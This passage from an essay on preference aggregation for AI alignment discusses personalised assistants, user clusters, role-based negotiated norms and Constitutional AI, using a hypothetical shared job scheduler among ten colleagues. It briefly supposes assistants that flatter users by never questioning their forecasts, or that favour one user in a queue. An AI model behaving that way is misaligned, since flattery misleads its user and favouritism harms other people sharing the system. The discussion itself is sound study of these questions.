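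A coarser version trains one model for each cluster of similar users, or offers several answers and lets the user choose. This needs less data from each person. But clusters based on sex or politics would fit many users badly, because members of the same group disagreed so much in the German and American ratings.

A more serious objection to personalisation is that an assistant's answers affect people other than its user. If Ada's assistant helps her jump the queue and Ben's helps him do the same, the group is back to its original dispute. Like private shares, personalisation suits local preferences but not global ones, such as Carla's wish that nobody build surveillance tools.

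It can also be bad for users. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that it narrows the information people see and reinforces the views they already hold, and some researchers have proposed limits for this reason. Ben may want an assistant that never questions his forecasts about the cooling system. If his colleagues think it should question them, the group has to decide together how far an assistant may go in pleasing its user, and that decision can't come from any single user's model.

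### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiated norms based on the AI system's role. People expect different things of a doctor, a referee and a friend, and they can often agree on these expectations even if they disagree about what makes a good life. A general-purpose assistant would follow standards suited to its role.

For the cluster, the ten might agree that a scheduler should never move someone up the queue as a favour, should give every user the reason for a delay, and should ask before it cancels a job. Ada and Ben can both accept these norms and still disagree about proteins and speech. The developers could then ask raters such as Ada which answer follows the agreement, rather than which one they prefer. Ada's wish for more hours would give her no legitimate reason to choose the answer that favours her, although she may still lie or interpret the agreement in her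 own favour.

The ten would still have to combine their views to agree on norms, and someone would have to use judgment when two norms conflict. Halpern and colleagues make both points about *Constitutional AI*, a method that trains a system on written principles. Suppose the norms require the scheduler to give reasons for delays and to keep Dev's medical appointment private. The norms alone don't determine what it should tell Carla when Dev's urgent job delays hers.

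A defender can answer that negotiation combines views better than a hidden Borda count, because people can give reasons, trade one rule for another, and see what they have agreed to. This seems right for ten colleagues who can meet in a room, but a system with a hundred million users needs representatives, and somebody has to choose them. Ali and colleagues warn that small groups of developers often define the norms, which can leave out other people's views. They also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that the central task is to find a fair process for deciding which values an AI system should follow.

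Existing roles can be unfair too. If schedulers have always served senior staff first, a system that follows the customs of its role will keep doing so until somebody renegotiates those customs. New kinds of system, such as an assistant that talks to millions of people at once, have few settled expectations to start from because nobody has long experience with them.

The ten could still combine norms with personalisation by negotiating a few rules for whatever affects others, such as the queue, and letting each assistant adapt to its user within those rules. The raters would then have far fewer questions to settle. But no agreement covers every case, and when two answers both follow the rules, the shared scheduler still has to choose between them. If the developers train it to do so with an ordinary reward model, adding another inferior copy of one answer can again change which answer wins.
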